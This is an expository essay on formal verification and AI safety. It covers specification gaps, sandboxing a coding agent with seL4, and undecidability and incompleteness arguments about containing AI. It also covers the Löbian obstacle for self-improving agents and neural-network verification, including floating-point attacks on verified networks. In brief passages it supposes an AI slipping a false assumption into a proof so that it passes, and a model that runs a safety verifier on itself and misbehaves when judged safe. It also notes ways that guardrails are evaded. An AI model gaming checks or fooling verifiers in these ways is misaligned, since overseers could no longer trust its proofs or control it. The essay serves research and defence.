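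The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. That might mean the code is good or that the specifications are too weak, so the researchers put back two bugs that Signal had already fixed. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. The specifications are therefore strong enough to exclude those two bugs, although both were already known.

### Who writes the specification

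As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining human work goes into specifying what to prove. The cryptography company Succinct had Claude formalise a proof about one of its protocols. Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Checking that a short theorem matches what its author meant is fairly easy, but checking a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean.

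A test that Anthropic ran in 2026 suggests how much a good specification helps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of old program versions containing 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow. In one of the methods they tried, the model attempted an informal proof that the code was correct. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers supplied exactly the rules they knew the programs had broken, which is a strong hint about where to look. Somebody writing a specification for new software has no such list. As the journalist Cade Metz points out, designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using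 an application.

Swarat Chaudhuri, a DeepMind researcher who worked on the Signal proofs, opposes letting AI write both the specifications and the proofs. In Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, he compares this to a candidate writing their own exam.

Even a model with no malicious intent can produce a misleading proof. Suppose a developer asks an AI system to prove that the coding agent never writes outside its folder, and the proof fails because a link inside the folder points outside it. Fixing the code might take days, so the system might instead add one line assuming that "the folder contains no links", and the checker would accept the resulting proof. Someone has to read the assumption to catch the problem, though anyone who does will see that it's false for many real folders.

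Similar problems arise in the software that runs AI models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build such software with machine-checked guarantees, for instance that customers whose requests share a processor can't see each other's data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among ways to improve AI security. Their example was a mechanism that provably stops an AI system from copying itself or its data out without permission. Proofs like these concern the code around a neural network, not the behavior of the network itself.

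Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply, has this kind of gap between theorem and program. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. The fast checker meant for daily use is written in C++, and the evidence that it agrees with the verified checker is that both gave the same answer on every test.

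### Guarding the folder

Similar proofs could support the claim that the operating system blocks every write outside the coding agent's folder.

On an ordinary Linux machine, current tools could probably verify the routine that checks whether a requested location is inside the folder. The routine takes an input, does one small job and stops, like a fuzz test's entry point. But the claim is about the whole system, in which many programs run at once. After the routine correctly approves a location, another program might replace part of the path with a link to somewhere else before the write happens, so the write lands outside the folder. Proofs about single-threaded programs, like those in the Anthropic study, don't cover this case.

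The rest of the Linux kernel, tens of millions of lines of code, would also stay in the trusted base, and there is good reason not to trust all of it. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers, in tests separate from those on the 21 known bugs, found a new flaw in the part of Linux that decides whether small programs may safely run inside the kernel. They also found a new flaw in macOS that could let a local user take ownership of certain files.

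A better design would use seL4 and avoid trusting Linux. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Thomas Sewell and colleagues proved that, in a suitably configured system, a program can change only what its permissions allow. The agent could run on ordinary Linux inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that seL4 keeps apart from everything else. The owner would put the folder on the virtual machine's only disk. Even if the agent took complete control of Linux, it couldn't write to any other files, even through a link, because none would be visible from inside the virtual machine.

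Someone could then aim to prove today that nothing the agent does inside the virtual machine changes a file outside it. The trusted base would include:

- the processor, the memory chips and the real disk
- the unproved parts of seL4, such as its start-up code
- the program that provides the virtual disk, unless somebody verifies it too
- the formal description of the permissions, which must match the actual settings
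- the proof checker and the model of the processor

Lists of a proof's assumptions tend to grow when someone examines the proof closely. The Ethereum Foundation examined a Lean proof about a RISC-V system and found that it relied on Lean's kernel and on the authors' own translation of the official RISC-V specification. The proof also relied on less common assumptions about memory and certain lookup tables.

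The folder claim also depends on the memory chips. In 2015, researchers at Google showed that a program could flip bits in memory it had no permission to change by repeatedly reading neighbouring memory, and could use this to take control of a Linux machine. Flipped bits could break the folder claim, unlike a leak through the cache, which only reveals information. The owner would therefore need memory that resists this attack, and the evidence for that would have to come from testing the chips.

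## What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

The proofs about seL4, CompCert and Signal's library each took work tailored to one program. Results going back to Alan Turing in 1936 show that nobody can build a single tool that takes any program and correctly reports whether it is safe. Several writers on AI safety infer from these results that nobody can verify an advanced AI system at all, but most of their arguments go further than the results justify.

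Turing proved that no checker can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever finishes on a given input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping at once if it is "loops". The checker would be wrong about this program, so it cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI model that would fool a safety verifier in the same way, by running the verifier on itself and misbehaving if the verdict is favourable.

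### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to nearly every question about what programs do. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does with each input, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property.

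The proof shows that a checker for any such property P would solve the halting problem. We can assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks P, because if it has P, the same argument works for the property of lacking P. Since P is non-trivial, some program G has it. To find out whether a program T halts on input i, we can build a program Q that takes any input x, runs T on i, ignores the result, and then runs G on x. If T halts on i, Q behaves exactly like G, so it has P. If T doesn't halt on i, Q never reaches G and loops forever on every input, so it lacks P. Checking Q for P would therefore determine whether T halts on i. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the checker can't exist.

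Rice's theorem covers only non-trivial properties of a program's behaviour. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes it too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer. Having more than 100 lines of code is a non-trivial property, but anyone can check it by counting the lines. The distinction matters in practice because a checker can enforce a rule about a program's text that guarantees something about its behaviour. For instance, a script in a language with no command for deleting files can't delete any.

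### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem implies that every checker fails on some program, but not that there is a single program on which every checker fails. For any single program and any yes-or-no question about it, either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. People may not know which one is right, but finding out means proving something about that program, as in the proof by Hoare's method for the three lines that swap two numbers.

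*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that although the halting problem is undecidable, an algorithm can answer it for some inputs, and that any algorithm that attempts the whole problem must fail on infinitely many. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could correct them all by adding a table of the right answers. Fixing a checker's mistakes one at a time therefore can't make it perfect.

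A checker can still fail safely. The script checker described earlier rejects any script whose file locations it can't work out in advance. By Rice's theorem, a sound checker of this kind will reject some harmless scripts, but the programmer can rewrite them in a form the checker accepts.

Even when a single program is safe, a particular theory may be unable to prove it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal theory can't prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. A program might search through all proofs in such a theory and delete the user's files if it finds a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the program is harmless, but the theory can't prove that. A stronger theory can, such as one that adds the first theory's consistency as an axiom, but relying on it means trusting more assumptions. Engineers who want a verifiable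 program have no reason to make its safety depend on such a search.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) apply these results to a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They consider a program that runs another program, T, on input i and then carries out an instruction that harms people. It harms people only if T halts, so an algorithm that recognised every harmful program would solve the halting problem. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

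That argument covers programs in general, but a superintelligence would be a single program. To apply the argument to it, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes an operation that harms people.

These assumptions aren't enough to make harm undecidable. A Python interpreter can run any program, within the limits of memory, and Python has commands for deleting files. But if the interpreter runs inside the coding agent's sandbox, attempts to delete a file outside the folder fail whatever program is running. The operating system doesn't have to predict whether the program will finish, because it only has to refuse the request. Harm is undecidable only if the machine can also carry out the harmful operation whenever an arbitrary computation finishes, which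 a safety engineer would try to prevent.

Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. The control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act in every other case. Engineers usually accept controls that block some harmless actions too. A lift, for example, won't move with its doors slightly open, even though most such trips would be harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues consider complete isolation and object that it would forfeit the benefits of superintelligence, but many other controls are possible between complete isolation and a control that never blocks anything harmless.

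They have a better argument against restricting what the machine can do. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, whereas people would want a superintelligence to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change. Perhaps no system that capable can be simple enough to verify. But that is a forecast about engineering, which computability theory doesn't settle. They also concede that people use phones every day without any formal guarantee that an app won't set off a catastrophe.

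One of their illustrations, the busy beaver problem, later turned out to support verification. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among machines with the same number of states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known five-state machine halted after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a proof, checked in Coq, that the record holder can't be beaten. The general problem remained undecidable, but the collaboration had settled every five-state case by combining general methods with arguments about particular machines. Six states were much harder, and the collaboration found one six-state machine whose halting depended on a number puzzle that nobody knew how to solve. Even a tiny program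 can therefore be very hard to verify if it wasn't designed to be verified.

### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, in the sense that its outputs always satisfy a given "judge" function. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture. If a developer starts with components that provably have a property and combines them only in ways that preserve it, every resulting system has the property. Infinitely many systems can be built this way.

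One design by Melo and colleagues adds a judge that checks the model's input and output. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless standard reply instead. As long as the model and the judge both finish, the system's output satisfies the judge whatever the model does. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

Agents raise a further problem because they run a model in a loop. Even if each run stops, the loop might not. A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up, as when a rule limits each bank transfer to $1,000 and an agent makes a hundred transfers. Melo and colleagues therefore want a counter or similar mechanism that forces the whole agent into a final state after a limited number of steps.

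One paper says that making halting decidable also makes other properties decidable, including alignment. This also requires a limit on input size, which the paper's neural-network example has. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program, T, for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has finished and 0 if it hasn't. The program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs 1 is the halting problem for T. If inputs have at most 20 bits, someone can find out by trying them all.

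Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a large enough computer could decide any such question about them. Melo and colleagues point out that this helps little. A machine with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and checking them all would take a far larger machine, which would then need checking too. A proof can avoid this exhaustive search by using the program's structure, as the proof of the swap program did when it covered about 18 billion billion cases with a few lines of algebra.

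### Who verifies the verifier

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues more broadly that people can never get a 100 percent guarantee of correctness, only a probability that rises as they add verifiers. He reasons that if a program checks a proof, something must check that program, and so on. The chain usually ends with a person whose reasoning nobody can verify.

Yampolskiy's argument explains well why every proof has a trusted base, but it applies equally to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, so it gives no special reason to doubt proofs about AI. He is also too optimistic in expecting extra verifiers to bring the probability of error close to zero, because verifiers may share a mistake, as happened among the 27 versions of a program in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

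His later survey, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), includes Jilk's more careful claim that no "general automated procedure" could ever confirm that an agent always obeys a given set of rules. That follows from Rice's theorem if "general" means the procedure must work for every agent.

The survey also quotes the argument that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. This confuses predicting behaviour with proving a limit on it. A chess engine regularly plays moves its programmers didn't expect, but they can prove that it never plays an illegal one if it can only choose from moves that a short, verified routine generates.

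### Proofs about complexity

More recent impossibility arguments use a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of around a million bits, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use. The 2021 survey *Impossibility Results in AI* lists Chaitin's theorem among the limits on what people can establish by deduction.

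Chaitin showed that any sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list has a limit on n beyond which it proves no statement of the form "K(x) is greater than n", where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x. Yet for every n, the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. Suppose n is a million, and a program searches the theory's proofs for one that some string has complexity above a million, then prints that string. The program needs some fixed amount of code, say 10,000 bits, plus about 20 bits to write down n. If it found such a proof, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that the theory had proved needs more than a million. A sound theory can't prove something false, so the search never succeeds.

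In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts this argument to guardrails, the filters that stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. He proves that for any checker, there is a truth about the forbidden prompts that the checker can't verify. He concludes that any policy will miss some harmful prompts.

The unverifiable truth in Vassilev's proof is that every algorithm that outputs the prompt x is longer than n. A guardrail does not need to prove this to block x. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, as Vassilev's argument requires, and a simple text search blocks them all, even though Chaitin's theorem prevents any checker from proving that the most complex ones are complex.

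He extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. The set of possible prompts is then finite, so a table listing the right verdict for each would be a perfect checker. The obstacle is practical and doesn't come from incompleteness: as he says of testing, there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through all the possible prompts.

Vassilev is much more convincing about why guardrails fail in practice. Attackers hide requests in poems, role-play and pictures made of text characters, and he cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. He also gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could be a request for history, academic cryptography or instructions for an attack, and the wording alone doesn't show which. Aristotle described the same difficulty with a law against wounding with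 an iron instrument, whose wording covered a man who hit someone while wearing a ring.

### A gap between a theorem and its corollary

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev's paper as a key inspiration and makes a similar argument more formally, so the step that fails is easier to find.

Hasan encodes an interaction with an AI system as a binary string x containing the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. He assumes that compliant strings are common, in the sense that there is a constant d such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m−d, so at least one compliant string of each such length has complexity m−d or more. The complexity of compliant strings therefore has no upper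 bound.

His theorem is that, for any sound theory T whose proofs a computer can list, and for all large enough n, T proves no statement of this form:

> P(x) and K(x) > n

The theorem is correct, and its proof is Chaitin's. But it doesn't establish the corollary that no such theory can certify all the compliant strings whose complexity exceeds a fixed bound. The theorem concerns proofs of P(x) together with K(x) > n, whereas certifying compliance requires proving only P(x). T may be able to prove P(x) even if it can't prove both.

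A simple policy shows that the corollary doesn't follow. Suppose a string complies exactly when it begins with 1. Then 2^(m−1) strings of length m comply, so the assumption holds with d = 1. Some of these strings are extremely complex, and T can't prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain bound. But T can prove that each of them complies, because compliance depends only on the first digit.

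More realistic policies can also be easy to check when the record is complex. Suppose a car must keep a gap at least as long as its stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres. If its record includes the speed, braking rate and gap, checking compliance takes one line of arithmetic. The record may also contain a camera image of 8 million bits, which could make it very complex without making the check harder.

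The corollary does hold for some policies. If x describes a program and complies exactly when that program never halts, no sound theory can certify every compliant x. Otherwise, someone could settle any halting question by running the program while searching for a proof that it never halts, since eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof. But this result comes from Turing's theorem and depends on what the policy requires.

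The gap also undermines Hasan's recommendation to attach to each output a proof of compliance that a verifier can check. If his corollary were true of a policy, some compliant outputs would have no such proof in the verifier's theory. Attaching proofs is sensible when the property is easy to check, but the theorem does not support it.

### When an agent must vouch for its successor

Incompleteness is a more serious obstacle when a system has to rely on its own reasoning. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes one such system, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code once it finds a suitable proof about the change. To approve a new version that also acts on proofs, an agent seems to need confidence that whatever the new version proves is true.

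A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 restricts how a theory can express such confidence. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where T is a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

> If T proves "□φ → φ", then T proves φ.

The statement "□φ → φ" means that φ is true if T proves it. T can prove this statement only when it can also prove φ itself.

1. By a technique of Gödel's, there is a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to "□ψ → φ".
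2. If T proves ψ, then it proves "□ψ → φ". It also proves □ψ, because a proof can be checked inside T. Together these give a proof of φ. This reasoning can itself be carried out in T, so T proves "□ψ → □φ".
3. By assumption, T proves "□φ → φ". It therefore proves "□ψ → φ", which is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
4. Since T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and then φ follows from "□ψ → φ".

If φ is "0 = 1", then "□φ → φ" means that T is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

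In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents that build successors like themselves, one after another, as tiles repeat across a floor. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in T that it is safe, and wants to hand over to a faster agent that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face. It has to reason in general terms:

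1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

To use step 2, the agent must prove that step in T for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including deleting the user's home directory. A sound theory can't prove that, so the agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

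An agent that uses a theory T could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T proves the weaker theory sound. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker theory. With a chain of four theories, each able to prove only the next one sound, the original agent could have three generations of successors, and the last couldn't approve another.

Löb's theorem is an obstacle when an agent's only evidence about its successor's choices is that the successor will have proved them safe in the agent's own theory, T. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this obstacle as forbidding full certification of a successor, which is too strong if certification means proving some stated property. The agent could prove that all its successor's writes still pass through the same verified sandbox without trusting anything the successor proves. A human reviewer who assumes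 that T is sound could also approve the successor, although that assumption would become part of the trusted base.

### Ways round the obstacle

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parametric polymorphism, the agent's goal is for the world to stay safe for at least κ steps, but the agent never learns the value of κ. If the successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the agent may conclude only that it is safe for κ − 1. The agent's own step brings the total back to κ, so it can approve a successor with the same theory. Losing one step in each inference is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. According to a comment on *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, the drawback is that such agents accept that they might be inconsistent after step κ, because their goals don't extend beyond it. This indifference is strange in an agent meant to keep people safe indefinitely.

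Limiting the length of proofs, as any real agent must, does not avoid Löb's theorem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states it precisely as follows. Let φ(k) be a claim that depends on a length limit k. Suppose the theory proves, for all k above some number, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit k. Then φ(k) has such a proof for all large enough k.

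The same theorem can be useful for establishing trust between programs. That paper considers a program that cooperates with another only if it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This is because "we both cooperate" is true if they can prove it, and the theorem then implies that a proof exists.

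Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. These replacements may describe a rational agent's beliefs better than the standard logics. But they don't let an ordinary mathematical theory prove itself sound, because the principles behind Löb's theorem still hold for provability in that theory.

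*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, and concludes that the formal obstacles limit self-improvement but don't rule it out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proposes restricting the computation itself, by bounding the evaluation of each change and allowing only a finite set of proposals. These restrictions resemble the limits that Melo and colleagues recommend and have the same drawback, since the agent can't consider improvements outside the set.

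Logical induction is the most developed theory of weaker trust. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. The algorithm revises its prices so that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. For example, if nobody has an efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at around 10 cents.

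A logical inductor (an algorithm that meets this condition) also learns to trust its future prices. Roughly, its price today for a statement, conditional on its price on a certain later day being above 80 cents, should be at least about 80 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this avoids paradox partly because the inductor has only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

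Statements about the market's current prices show why the imprecision helps. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but if the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worthless. For later versions of this sentence, the price settles very close to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably tell whether it will be above or below that.

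Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it isn't designed to make decisions. Its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how quickly they arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues' convergent estimates of risk had the same weakness. An agent that met the conditions perfectly could still be badly wrong to trust its future beliefs on any finite number of days, including the day it had to decide whether to hand over to a successor.

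## Exact guarantees about neural networks

No algorithm can check every program, but it is still possible to prove properties of a single trained network. An image classifier, for example, is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, so it always finishes. The hard parts are computing a proof in a reasonable time and finding a property precise enough to prove.

Researchers have worked most on local robustness. For a given input x₀ and distance r, it means:

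> Every input within distance r of x₀ gets the same class as x₀.

Distance here usually means the largest change to any one number in the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. If each number can rise or fall by one level or stay the same, there can be more than 10^1,465 possible images. That is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. The proof wouldn't establish that the network's chosen class is right, since a network that labels every image a cat is robust at any distance.

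### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to look for such a proof. It works through the network from input to output, calculating a lower and an upper bound for each number the network computes.

The following network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

```
h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
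h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

The network assigns class A if y is above 0.5 and class B otherwise. At the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 0, so y is 2 and the class is A. Suppose someone wants to prove robustness at r = 0.5, meaning each input can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, so h₁ does too.
2. The sum minus 2 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
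3. The output y is therefore at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

Since 0 is below 0.5, the method can't certify that the class stays A. But the class does stay A, because the output y never falls below 1. When the sum is 2 or less, h₂ is 0 and y equals the sum, which is at least 1. When the sum is above 2, y is the sum minus (the sum minus 2), which is 2.

The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires both inputs to be 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires both to be 1.5. No input meets both conditions. Interval bounds certify this network at distances below 0.375, but the network is robust at every distance below 0.75.

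*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, a 2021 textbook, acknowledges that these methods can make "stupid mistakes" through overestimation, though they work well in practice. It also describes theorems showing that interval bounds can work on a network built to approximate the original, but that network is probably exponentially large.

A better method, called linear bound propagation, keeps track of formulas as well as numbers. Over this range, h₂ is at most (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2, a straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends. So y is at least (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. Since x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, y is also at least 1, and the proof succeeds.

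### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds also become loose in larger networks. A verifier can then use branch and bound, picking a ReLU unit that could be either on or off and checking the two cases separately. In the small network, h₂ is the only such unit. If h₂ is off, y equals h₁, which is at least 1. If h₂ is on, y is exactly 2, so both cases are safe.

The verifier calculates bounds for each case and drops the case if the bounds prove the property there. If it finds an input that the network misclassifies, the property is false. Otherwise it splits the case again on another unit. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear within that case, and a standard method can solve it exactly. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, the search always ends with a proof or a counterexample, so the method is complete.

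A network with 300 ReLU units could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, so the search can finish in a practical amount of time only if good bounds eliminate nearly all of them early.

This is probably unavoidable in general. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but an algorithm that quickly settled every case would also quickly solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

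One of those problems is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true, and a ReLU network can encode it. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1, so ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The sum of such units, one for each clause, is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. The network also needs some extra units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. A verifier that can tell whether the sum ever reaches 0 can therefore solve the logic problem.

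But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and tools often do well on particular cases. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes 100 problems built this way, with up to 100 variables. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

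The 2026 competition had 30 sets of problems, compared with the 25 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

Many of these problems concern local robustness, but others concern how a system should behave. One set covers 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Others involve checking whether a network that looks up database records stays within an error limit, or whether a controller keeps a simple system safe when it starts from any state in a given range. The controller problems cover much more than the neighbourhood of one input, but their networks have only about 1,000 to 4,000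 parameters and two to six inputs.

The largest network whose size the organisers list is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. These problems date from 2022, so the largest listed network is no bigger than it was four years earlier. A language model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large.

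The difference is much greater for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The competition's main transformer problems use image classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Given 100 seconds for each case, α,β-CROWN proved robustness to changes of one brightness level in 123 of 200 cases.

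Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One of the competition's networks, trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels, classified 83.5 percent of test images correctly, and a verifier proved 66 percent both correct and robust. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of eight levels, the figures were 57.2 percent and 35.5 percent.

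Sometimes a property can't be proved because it is false. Of 45 robustness claims about networks that read traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and no tool proved any. The best of these networks classified 96 percent of ordinary German road signs correctly.

A verifier is also a program that can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winning tool received one penalty, on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples from standard searches.

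Some mistakes by verifiers are hard to catch. A tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the competition's overall winner. This could be an advance, but the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The designers of this problem set had already removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that this makes it a poor test for faulty verifiers. ACT also had 10 wrong or unsupported results on other problems.

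Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers built with Anthropic's coding agent over two months, came second in the main track without a penalty. This is encouraging, but a clean competition record doesn't prove a verifier sound. Ladner and colleagues have a better long-term plan to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check. People would then need to trust only the checker, just as Lean users need to trust only its kernel.

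### Real numbers and rounded ones

Many verifiers use exact real-number arithmetic in their analysis, but the computers that run networks round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers can therefore get slightly different outputs from the same network if they add the same numbers in a different order.

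Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding can invalidate a robustness claim. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs for which a complete verifier's robustness claims were wrong on a real machine. They also designed a network's architecture and weights so that a verifier using looser bounds would give a wrong answer.

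Rounding errors of around a ten-millionth would hardly matter in the two-input example, where the output stays at least 0.5 above the boundary between the classes. They matter when a verifier certifies an input with almost no margin, and an attacker can search for such inputs.

The competition's organisers had the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the input limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required inputs to be exactly within the limits and ran every counterexample on fixed versions of the software. But Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs extremely close to a boundary, the verdict may still depend on how a particular machine runs the network.

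Verifiers can widen their bounds to include every possible rounding error. The developers of one competitor, PyRAT, say that it does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. As with Hoare's proof of the swap program, an exact guarantee has to specify the machine's arithmetic.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, 2019) presents a different kind of certificate for networks too large for branch and bound. The user adds random noise to each of many copies of an input, runs the network on them and takes the most common class.

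Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets class A. If p is more than one half, the majority class stays A for every input closer than

> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here distance is straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, if p is 0.977, R is about 2σ.

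The formula comes from considering the worst possible network. Moving the input also moves its noisy copies, so some may leave the region where the network answers A. The probability of A falls fastest if that region has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. Even then, the probability stays above one half until the input has moved a distance R.

The theorem is exact, but p has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all of 1,000 noisy copies get class A. If p were below 0.993, the chance of that result would be less than 1 in 1,000. The user can therefore claim a radius of about 0.62 with 99.9 percent confidence. If 100,000 copies all got class A, the radius would rise to about 0.95 at the same confidence.

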